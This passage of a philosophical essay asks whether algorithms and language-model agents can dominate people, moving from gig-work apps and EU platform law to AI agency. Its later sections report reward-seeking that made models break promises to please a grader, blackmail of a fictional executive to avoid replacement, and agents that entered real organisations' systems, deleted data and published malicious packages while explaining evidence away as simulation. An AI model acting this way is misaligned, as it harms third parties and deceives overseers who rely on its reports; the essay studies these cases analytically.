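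Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease. They suspect that anyone would be disturbed to receive a prison sentence from a machine, even a perfectly just one. They think this is because a person facing a human judge can judge him in return. She can blame or resent him, and he will probably feel it, so in this respect they are vulnerable to each other. She can criticise a program, but it makes no sense to resent one. She could blame the designer, but he is far removed from her case and may truthfully say that he could not have foreseen it.

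This bears on answerability, the disputed condition that a dominator must be able to understand the complaints people address to it. Sparks and Jayaram hold that the program's inability to answer for itself doesn't show that it dominates the people subject to it, but may be a loss to them. That seems right, since a person turned down by a machine isn't dominated by it, but also has nobody there who could see her point. The example doesn't settle whether a dominator must be answerable, though, because the program already fails the discretion condition.

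### The legislator who dies

Living people could have stopped Robodebt, but Blunt has imagined a case in which nobody alive could stop the machines. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) report in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* that Blunt's legislator organises a dominating regime through a set of automata and dies soon afterwards. Suppose, for example, that the automata detain anyone who goes outdoors after dark, and that nobody left alive knows how to turn them off.

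While the legislator lived, he dominated these people, since he could lift the curfew whenever he liked. After his death, nobody can lift it. He chose the terms on which they live, but he can no longer give or withhold permission, so they have nothing to gain by flattering him. If only agents can dominate, and the automata just carry out their instructions, his subjects stopped being dominated when he died. They are in the same position as workers who lose their jobs through a lottery that nobody can stop.

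This result is awkward because the curfew is as strict as before. A republican who defines freedom as the absence of domination must either say that people who can never go out at night are free or admit that something without a will can also take freedom away. The second answer is more plausible. It lets us say that the legislator's death ended people's dependence on his will but left another evil in place.

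Theorists of structural domination disagree about the case. Hasan, who holds that institutions dominate, could say that the regime still dominates people after the legislator's death. Gourevitch would ask whether anyone still defends or maintains the system. On this view, if a guild of engineers oils the automata every week and could let them rust, the people under curfew still have masters. Gädeke would ask whether the regime raises some people above others and whether human practices sustain it. Automata that treat everyone alike and need no human help seem to fall outside her theory, like the deities and aliens she sets aside.

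Muldoon and Raekstad call it a case of algorithmic domination, because an algorithm directly determines how an uncontrolled power operates on people. They also wish to remain agnostic about whether only agents can dominate. These positions seem hard to reconcile, because on their own definition somebody is dominated only if another party can interfere with her choices. Once the legislator is dead, the only parties that could be doing so are the automata.

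The pure case, in which no person controls the machines, must be rare, because most machines need electricity, repairs and somebody's permission to keep running. It may also be unstable. Suppose that a clerk finds the off switch ten years later and tells no one. The people under the machines now have a master, because the clerk can switch the machines off, even though the machines behave exactly as they did before.

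### Working for an app

Some writing on algorithms and domination concerns people who drive passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. These companies usually treat their workers as independent contractors, and their software does much of what a supervisor would do. Muldoon and Raekstad say that someone is subject to algorithmic domination if and only if she is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines at least part of how that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm can issue instructions without a human first interpreting or deciding on them.

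Under the definition, the algorithm is a means by which someone exercises a dominating power that already exists, and is not itself a dominator. They even avoid saying that the software makes decisions, because they don't want to suggest that it is an agent.

They divide a boss's power into control over information, tasks, and rewards and punishments, and they use earlier studies of the apps to argue that software increases all three. Rosenblat and Stark (2016) found that Uber showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers could not tell whether a trip was worth taking. Other studies describe workers who share information on WhatsApp and Facebook to guess how the software behaves. Callum Cant's book *Riding for Deliveroo* (2019) describes riders who had to follow the app's instructions exactly. Lee and colleagues (2015) heard from drivers who worried about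 losing their work when their average rating fell below 4.7 out of 5, one of whom felt "at the mercy of random people".

This research is mostly qualitative, so it is better evidence of what the companies can do than of how often they do it, but domination depends on the power to interfere. Many apps change what they offer for a trip from minute to minute, and Muldoon and Raekstad count this as interference because it alters the worker's options. One objection is that, by this standard, every shop interferes with its customers when it raises a price, and a firm in fierce competition may have no choice about its prices. The studies help to answer this objection. The apps can also adapt their offers to the individual, and workers have to guess how refusing one offer will affect the next. A company that can make a driver's future offers worse because she turned one down can penalise her for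 refusing, which is interference even on a narrower definition.

The passengers who rate a driver are less clearly dominators. She rarely loses her job over a single bad rating, and the passengers do not coordinate, so they are not a latent team. The company decides how low her rating can fall before it dismisses her.

### When no human intervenes

According to Muldoon and Raekstad, a company's owners and managers share beliefs and intentions about how to run the work, and so dominate the workers as a group agent. They think this would remain true even if the software needed almost no human help. In their view, the morally important fact is that the owners and managers choose to introduce and sustain the system.

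In a case like Blunt's, someone can have chosen an arrangement without still sustaining it. The legislator chose his automata, but he stopped being anyone's master when he could no longer recall them. A company dominates its drivers now because it can still change the software. If it lost that ability, it would be responsible for what followed because it had installed the software, but it would no longer be the drivers' master.

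It is harder to say whether a company interferes intentionally with a driver nobody there has heard of. When a company cuts 300 factory jobs, someone has to turn the number into a list of names. At an app company, software can draw up the list and close the accounts, perhaps without any employee reading it. But if a personnel file can be part of what a company knows about its workers, so can a database. The company has set a threshold, knows that drivers who fall below it will lose their income, and has a record of who they are. A driver who loses her account through an unnoticed programming error is more like the victim of an accident, until the company learns of the error and decides not to fix it.

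A comparison with cooperatives supports the view that the power belongs to the company. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has its own software for matching couriers with orders and calculating their routes and delivery times. The couriers own and manage the cooperatives, so they can decide together what the software should aim for and how much time a delivery should take. Muldoon and Raekstad warn that this is no guarantee, because managers could come to dominate a cooperative whose members don't use their votes. But if similar software can serve workers in one organisation and help to dominate them in another, the difference lies in who controls it.

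### A boss without moods

Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, uses a different idea of freedom and reaches a gloomier conclusion about the software itself. On this view, a free person expresses who she is through her choices, so she must be able to foresee roughly what they will lead to. If a diner always orders the healthiest dish but always receives something else at random, she can't use her choices to become healthier. Donoghue argues that workers under algorithmic management are in a similar position, partly because systems that learn from data are hard to predict and partly because nobody can get to know these systems as one gets to know a person.

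Donoghue interviewed a courier whom Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, sent into central London on a first shift. When it got late, the courier stopped ringing doorbells and took about a dozen parcels back to the depot. The courier then received an apparently automated email saying that Amazon expected its couriers to deliver every parcel whatever the circumstances. The courier wrote back to ask for some leniency on a first day and got much the same answer. Donoghue says a human supervisor would at least have understood why someone might not want to knock on strangers' doors late at night.

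Donoghue also cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California, in which two-thirds said the companies had temporarily or permanently closed their accounts. Of those drivers, 18% said they went on to lose their car and 12% their home. Two campaigning groups, one of them a drivers' organisation, ran the survey, so drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey still shows how much a driver can lose when a company closes their account.

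A program has no moods for a worker to suffer from or make use of. Donoghue's conclusion from this fact is the opposite of Sparks and Jayaram's. Donoghue observes that an employee with an unpleasant manager can at least see when the manager is having a bad day and wait until the next day to ask for a rise. To a republican, an employee who studies her manager's face before speaking shows the classic symptom of domination. She is better able to get by than someone who faces an unreadable machine, but she is no less dependent.

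Even so, Donoghue is right that workers lose some influence when a company replaces their supervisors with software. A slave who flatters a master gains a little influence, though no control. Workers managed by software lose that kind of influence, and they gain no control unless somebody gives it to them. They also can't always rely on the predictability that Sparks and Jayaram promise. Sparks and Jayaram have in mind rules that people can learn in advance, like those in tax software, but a pricing system that keeps updating itself may treat the same choice differently next week. Donoghue argues that an explanation after the event may not help much, because it comes too late for the decision it explains and the system may have changed since.

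The software may not be to blame for everything these workers complain of. The employees in Donoghue's research who felt secure had a union that had negotiated limits on discipline, and they could go to an employment tribunal. The workers under algorithms were mostly independent contractors, who sometimes have unions but usually lack an employee's legal protection against unfair dismissal. If a company gave its contractors the same protections as employees and kept the software, much of the difference might disappear. Donoghue recognises that algorithmic management and contractor status often occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

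### Developers, deployers and everyone else

A government or company often buys its software from another firm, so the developer of a system and its user may be different parties. Maas groups the two together and argues that both have power over the people the system affects. Maas uses an account of dependence from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. If I have a goal that I can't reach alone, and you can take the step that would let me reach it, then I depend on you and you have power over me. A loan applicant can't approve her own loan, and the bank can, so the bank has power over her. If she also can't hold anyone to account for the system's decisions, there is at least a potential for domination. How serious it is depends on whether she could try another bank, how badly she needs the loan, and whether anyone has to answer for a mistake.

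This establishes the bank's power more clearly than the developer's. A developer that sells a finished program and has no further involvement has influenced what happens to the applicant but has no power over her. If the developer can still change the program remotely or withdraw it, it has a power of its own. A regulator who controlled only the bank would leave that power in place, which is a good reason to count the developer as a second dominator.

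Maas is less consistent about whether the system itself can dominate. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2025) describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subjected to it. The dissertation treats an algorithmic system as an agent because, unlike a tree or a mountain, it changes its state depending on whom it interacts with, but by that test an automatic door is an agent too. Elsewhere Maas takes what seems the better view, that such descriptions are shorthand because a system's output can't be separated from the people who build and use it.

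Maas concludes that innovators are the dominators. Law and custom, especially in the United States, leave people largely free to release new technology, and regulation comes later if at all. On this view, everyone in a digital society is therefore dominated, even a person whom no system has yet affected, because the next successful innovator could upset her life without asking her. But an innovator who has not yet built anything has no power over such a person. Like the worker between jobs, this person is only at risk of domination. Her complaint is against the state, which could regulate innovation and does not.

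In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) attributes the power to dominate both to algorithms and to the companies behind them. In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements for rings won't follow him across his devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him, much as a slave does to please a master who could punish him. But the shopper is avoiding a nuisance, and nobody at the advertising company knows that he is planning to propose. The company has a great deal of power over what he sees, but the example doesn't show that the algorithm has a will to which he is subject. Hamilton finds no conflict with Sparks and Jayaram, since they say only that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions.

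More radical republicans think that looking for a dominating company misses part of the problem. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so its users, and sometimes governments, come to depend on a few firms. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on technology from Apple and Google. Michael Thompson adds that the powerful can shape people's habits and values until an arrangement that serves the powerful seems natural, which he calls constitutive domination. For example, someone who has clicked "accept" many times may no longer regard it as a choice.

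This dependence on the network and the habit explains why a right to leave a platform may be worth little, and why regulating one firm may only make room for the next. It gives us no reason to call the network or the habit a master. The firms design their apps to encourage the habit and can redesign them. The dependence helps explain how the firms gained so much power, but they are still the ones who can use it.

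### Putting a human back

If domination by an algorithm is domination by the people who use it, the remedy is to control those people. The European Union tries to do this in its 2024 Platform Work Directive, partly by requiring companies to involve human beings in their decisions again. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that would harm her as much. The company must give her its reasons in writing. She can ask for an explanation of other decisions that an automated system takes or supports, and the company must name someone she can discuss them with. If she asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the company must correct it or compensate her. Companies must also employ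 enough trained staff to oversee their systems. These staff must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the company may not punish them for doing so. The rules on human review protect genuine contractors as well as employees.

The rules still let software set pay and hand out work, as long as the company explains its decisions when asked. So they help most when a driver loses an account, and less when unpredictable offers make it hard to plan a week's income. A review also comes after the decision, so it does little to help a driver predict what the system will do.

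Sparks and Jayaram's argument suggests a different worry, that the directive hands discretion back to officials. Suppose an employee of the company has to approve several hundred account closures a day. If she approves whatever the software proposes, the drivers are subject to the company's rules exactly as before. If she decides each case herself, the drivers again have a supervisor whose likes and dislikes can affect her decisions. They also have someone who can understand why a courier stopped ringing doorbells late at night, and who has to put her reasons in writing. But although she can save a driver's account, she cannot change the rule that put it at risk. To change the rule, the drivers would need some control over the company itself.

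## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. Where no law requires a human to make the decision, a delivery company could let such an agent close its couriers' accounts. Suppose the company tells the agent to keep unreliable couriers off the app and lets it read their records and messages. The agent finds that a courier took a dozen parcels back to the depot, asks her why, considers her answer and decides whether she keeps her account. She again has a reason to be polite, because no rule in the software settles her case.

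Sparks and Jayaram argued that automated officials cannot dominate anyone, but their argument does not cover AI advanced enough to have something like a will. A language-model agent that weighs a courier's excuse may be an example, or it may only produce the kind of text that people with wills produce.

### From predicting text to taking action

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

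The result can still only produce text. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop. A program gives the model a written goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model writes its reasoning and then a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The model then writes its next request. If the context grows too long, the program replaces much of it with a summary. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or when it runs out of time.

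*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, gives the example of a person asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent might look up showtimes and reviews, consider what the person has liked before, and pay for a seat. The paper describes agency as a cluster of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, expecting certain results from actions, choosing between actions, planning, learning from what happens, and doing all this without outside control. A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree, and even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has some of them.

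The philosopher Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), also treats agency as a profile and not a single property. He uses five dimensions:

- goal-directedness: the system seeks out certain states and restores them when something disturbs them;
- autonomy: it starts and directs its own activity, and learns instead of relying on what its designer built in;
- efficacy: it changes the world without anyone else's help;
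- planning: it takes steps now for the sake of results much later;
- intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account it can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

Dung judged that plain language models lacked autonomy and efficacy because they wait for a prompt and can only reply with text. Running a model in a loop gives it much of both. In the 2026 incidents described below, agents worked for 10 to 34 hours without a message from a human. They needed a prompt to begin, but employees also start work when told to.

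An agent with this much autonomy and efficacy can interfere with people. Dung's other dimensions are more relevant to whether it has anything that counts as a will.

### Beliefs and roles

Dung holds that a system has beliefs only if it has states that carry information, can combine with different goals, and change with the evidence. A courier's file carries information, but it does nothing until somebody reads it. A model is a better candidate for having beliefs if changing what it represents as true changes what it does.

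Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment of this kind on versions of OpenAI's model o3 that had no safety training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that presented a false claim as fact. Some described an OpenAI grader that rewards computer code with single quotation marks. The documents never showed an AI acting on the claim. After training on them, the model did programming exercises whose instructions did not mention the claim. In one published transcript, the model writes that the grader rewards single quotation marks and uses them throughout its code. It picked up a claim in one setting and combined it with an aim in another, much as a person does with a belief.

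Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite work by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, which has distinct internal patterns for tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell, so the representation was helping to influence what the model did.

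Some people object that a language model only plays a role. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors made the best-known version of this point in a 2023 paper, *Role Play with Large Language Models*. Suppose you play twenty questions with a chatbot and it says it has thought of an object. If you regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It played the part of someone with an object in mind but had never settled on one. Chai and Railton similarly say that chatbots lack a unified self and simulate traits such as supportiveness only "in a shallow, behavioral way".

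The objection is a good reason to distrust what a model says about itself, but a weaker reason to deny that it has beliefs, because the implanted claim about quotation marks affected the code as well as the conversation. In List and Pettit's account of agency, a state is a belief because of the part it plays in steering the system. If a role steers a system in this way for hours, through situations nobody scripted, it becomes hard to distinguish playing an agent from being one. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a system that merely plays at self-preservation could do serious harm, and a model that merely plays a strict manager can likewise deprive a courier of her account.

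What matters is whether the role is stable enough to amount to a set of goals.

### Whether its preferences hold together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model a long series of questions about which of two outcomes it would prefer.

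They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's answers. On this scale each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers the first of two outcomes is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the answers and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

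Larger models also had more consistent preferences. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a parrot to a painting, the painting to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read the description, which suggests that the ranking exists in the model and is not only a product of the analysis.

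These results are evidence of motivation and some rationality, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem that a model's choices stay the same when a question is reworded. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This keeps the order from distorting the ranking, but the model's individual answers can still depend on the order. If a model always chose the first option, the method would record it as indifferent between all the options.

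Changing the kind of question makes a larger difference. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny such a preference if asked directly. People's choices can also reveal a bias they sincerely deny, but the company that uses the agent still could not rely on asking it whether it treats all couriers alike.

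The preferences of large models are therefore consistent when researchers average over many similar questions, and less consistent when the format of the questions changes. Stated preferences are also only indirect evidence of what an agent will do when it has tools and a task.

### Whether it tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the abilities they have. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough, and a test score alone does not separate the two. So they measured a model's abilities on small subtasks, calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compared this with what it actually did:

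goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm and the model's towers average 17 cm, but it could reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job. Its score is then 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choices.

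Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, and all eight took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, so effort seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model.

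These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the experiment measured only how well they pursued a goal they were given. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings without making its task easier or harder. The agent coped with these changes and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it.

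By 2026, lack of persistence was no longer the main problem with language-model agents. In one of the incidents below, an agent spent several hundred steps trying to register an account because its plan required one, which is more effort than most people would make.

### Pleasing the grader

An agent can persistently pursue a goal its developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model may learn to aim for high scores instead of the task itself. While the grader rewards good work, both aims produce the same behaviour, so watching the model does not reveal which one it has learned.

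Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on false documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they are aiming at its approval. The documents give the two authorities opposite preferences because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that everyone wants the same thing.

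They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. Then they applied it to o3 at four stages of its reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

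Another task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader wanted the job done no matter what and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
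|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These unfinished versions of a model lacked the safety training that companies give their products. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the late version had beliefs and an aim, and it acted as we would expect from the two together. It satisfies the first three conditions of agency better than a more honest but less consistent model would.

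An agent like this might treat the courier fairly for years because it expected the company's scoring system to reward fairness. If the company changed the scoring, or the agent came to think that nobody was scoring it, its treatment of her could change suddenly. Unlike the people who set its incentives, she would have no control over it.

### Threats in an imaginary company

To dominate the courier, the agent must also be able to interfere with her on purpose. The clearest early evidence that models can do this came from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the version with the highest blackmail rates, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the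 affair in 96% of runs unless he dropped the plan.

The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office, but much stronger evidence that a model can do it. A threat counts as interference on Pettit's definition because it attaches a penalty to one of a person's options, and making a good one requires knowing what that person wants and fears. The model had worked out which of the executive's choices it needed to change and what would change it, whereas the table-top robot had no information that the child wanted a tunnel.

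If the executive had been real, he would have been at the model's mercy even before it wrote to him. The model had access to his secret and could send the threat, and nothing but its own decision could have stopped it.

The man being threatened was fictional, and the model may have suspected this. In one variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It made the threat in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. So the threats do not seem to have depended on the model thinking that nobody would get hurt.

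### Real systems taken for simulations

In the incidents of 2026, the agents made the opposite mistake. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the computer systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. At first, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation.

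In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation because the explanation had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. To examine three of the incidents closely, the researchers read each model's reasoning and interrupted copies of the record to question the model. They also edited the evidence in front of it and let it continue, to see whether its actions changed.

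During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When the researchers asked at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero.

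An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real. It concluded it was inside a sealed copy and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of runs when the researchers replayed up to ten steps from that point. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the situation was real, it always stopped.

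Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new packages, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a real database. It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, but clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

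When the model was choosing its plan, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped publishing the package by that route only when told unmistakably that the target was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Under Dennett's test, we attribute to a system the beliefs that help us predict it. The belief that it was in a simulation is a poor predictor of what Mythos 5 did, because the model acted the same way when it said that it might not be in one. We predict its behavior much better by assuming that it would carry on unless something plainly ruled out a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. An interpretability tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences gave some sign that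 the situation was real at 19% of the steps where the model called it simulated. But the tool can produce false output, and the researchers regard this as weak evidence.

This is a failure of rationality, because a belief should respond to evidence and guide action, and this one did little of either. But an agent doesn't have to be perfectly rational. People who badly want to finish something also explain away bad news, and we still consider them agents.

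### Whether a mistaken agent interferes

An actor who wounds someone by firing a gun he believes is a prop has done harm without intending to interfere with anybody. A model that sincerely believes no real person is affected seems to be in the same position. This excuse applies more fully to some of the three models than to others.

It doesn't cover Opus 4.7, because that model usually said the company and its users were real. Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it had permission to do. A bailiff who empties the wrong flat because he misread the address still takes the furniture intentionally, and he knows the people who live there will be without it. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident more worrying, but Opus 4.7 comes closer to interfering on purpose.

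The research model has the best claim to the excuse. It had looked for evidence, although it read that evidence with a bias, and it stopped once it recognised a real company. The model was like Pettit's man with the key in his drawer, if he had tried the key in what he took to be stage scenery. Recognising the company was like learning what the key opened. It gave the model the power to interfere knowingly, and for a moment the company depended on the model's willingness to stop. Stopping doesn't prove that the model lacked this power, since a kind master also has the power to interfere and chooses not to use it.

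Mythos 5 is an intermediate case. Someone who suspects that a gun is loaded and avoids checking can't claim the actor's excuse. Soon after choosing its plan, Mythos 5 said in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen close to zero, although the evidence had grown stronger. If it dismissed a suspicion so that it could continue, it took a known risk with other people's choices. That is worse than an accident, but it isn't quite interference in Pettit's sense, because the model was trying to get a piece of information and wasn't considering anyone's options.

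Later tests suggest that whether a model does severe harm depends heavily on what it writes about the people affected. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after writing that the situation was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 wrote that the machines were real but the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the machines and the people were real.

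This is only slightly more reassuring than the threats of 2025. If a model won't knowingly hurt people but easily decides that they aren't real people, their safety depends on how well it reasons. It also won't have that excuse in most ordinary work. The agent that manages couriers has no reason to think they are characters in an exercise. Not every incident of 2026 involved a faulty connection, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

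### Whether it could have done otherwise

The benefits program in the last section failed the discretion condition because it could not exempt anyone from its rule. A language-model agent can make exceptions, but some of the variation in what it does is due to chance, which is not discretion. These systems generate text partly at random, so an agent might close one courier's account and leave another's open in an identical case.

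The better evidence is that the models' choices vary with reasons. Opus 4.7 held back when it learned that it had no authorisation. The researchers also replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end the task, without penalty, if the exercise had broken down. With that instruction, the model always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone. It had attacked when it lacked that option, so it was choosing between alternatives.

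In the jailer's case, the kidnapper had the discretion. The operator had less control over these agents than the kidnapper had in that case, although a firm instruction can stop them. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch nothing outside its task, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. When it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An operator whose instructions lose their effect this quickly does not control each step, and nobody was giving instructions during the incidents. The courier's agent likewise decides most cases without asking anyone.

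Training gives a model its dispositions, but that does not make its choices the developer's. Upbringing gives people their dispositions too, and a master raised to be cruel is still a master. If the developer can retrain or withdraw the model, as with any other software, then the developer also has power, but the model keeps its own.

As for answerability, the disputed condition, these agents understand complaints very well. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. The research model admitted, at least in part, that its reasoning had been biased. But such admissions often didn't change what the agents did. Asked whether it would continue if it knew that the target was real, the research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually after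 arguing that the target was simulated. A person who agrees with a complaint but ignores it is still answerable. The difficulty with a language-model agent is that whatever made the commitment may no longer exist when somebody tries to enforce it.

### Which entity would be the master

"Claude" or "the agent" could refer to the weights, one running copy, the character that training has given to every copy, or all the copies together.

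The weights alone are a poor candidate because they are a file that can sit on a disk for a year without representing anybody. They determine how a copy would respond to the courier's message, but nothing reads the message until a copy runs.

A running copy has beliefs about particular people, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that these beliefs belong to the copy. Other copies with the same weights, which saw the evidence piece by piece, mostly reached the opposite conclusion. Even a single run is less unified than a person is over an afternoon. After the program replaced part of Mythos 5's context with a summary for the second time, the share of answers in which it admitted a possible effect on real systems rose from almost zero to about 40%.

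Chai and Railton describe the unity of the self in AI agents as an unsolved problem, but point out that companies also lack a unified psyche and still pursue goals of their own. A company survives changes of staff because new people take over its files and procedures. An agent that keeps notes can likewise survive a change of context or of copies. The best candidate for the courier's master is therefore the whole running system, including the model, its notes and its tools. That system resembles an employer if it manages her account for years, but a mugger with an opportunity if it lasts only an hour.

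The trained character explains why different copies behave alike. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs, and in all four the model mistook the same company for its target. But a character is a set of dispositions, and it acts only through the copies that have it. It matters to the courier because she can infer from it what the next copy will probably do.

Many copies of a model might form a latent team if each could count on the others to join in, but acting alike is not enough. Anthropic found no coordination in any of the incidents, and each Opus 4.7 run attacked the company without needing the others. Unlike strangers in a park, each copy has good evidence of how the others would respond, because it can go by its own response. But it would still have to know that the others existed and could help, which the copies in the incidents did not. One of Anthropic's later simulations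 included a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out an attack. None of the current models used it to attack, but copies could learn about each other from a board like that.

As with a company and its managers, a check on one of these may leave the power of another in place. Shutting down the copy that handles the courier's account would not protect her from its replacement. Only the developer can retrain the weights, which would change every copy. While preparing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that taught the model to give up on impossible tasks and another without them. It released the second because employees found it easier to work with, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. That decision affected every copy, including the one that later published the malicious package.

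The courier may therefore be subject to the running agent, to the company that deploys it and can switch it off, and to a developer she has never dealt with. Only the agent will read her message. If she persuades it that ringing doorbells at midnight was a bad idea, she keeps her account for now. But a new copy may take over her case tomorrow, and it will have a record of the conversation only if the old copy made one.

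## An organisation run partly by AI systems

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real jobs, put a language-model agent named Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna received a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of 100,000 dollars, with instructions to design the shop, choose the stock and hire staff. In August, on Luna's recommendation, Andon Labs dismissed one of the shop's employees. The company knows of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human.

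### Who ran the shop

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how the work was divided. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It set the prices and opening hours and watched the shop through security cameras. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's own voice, lists staff schedules among the dozens of decisions Luna makes each day, mostly without human input.

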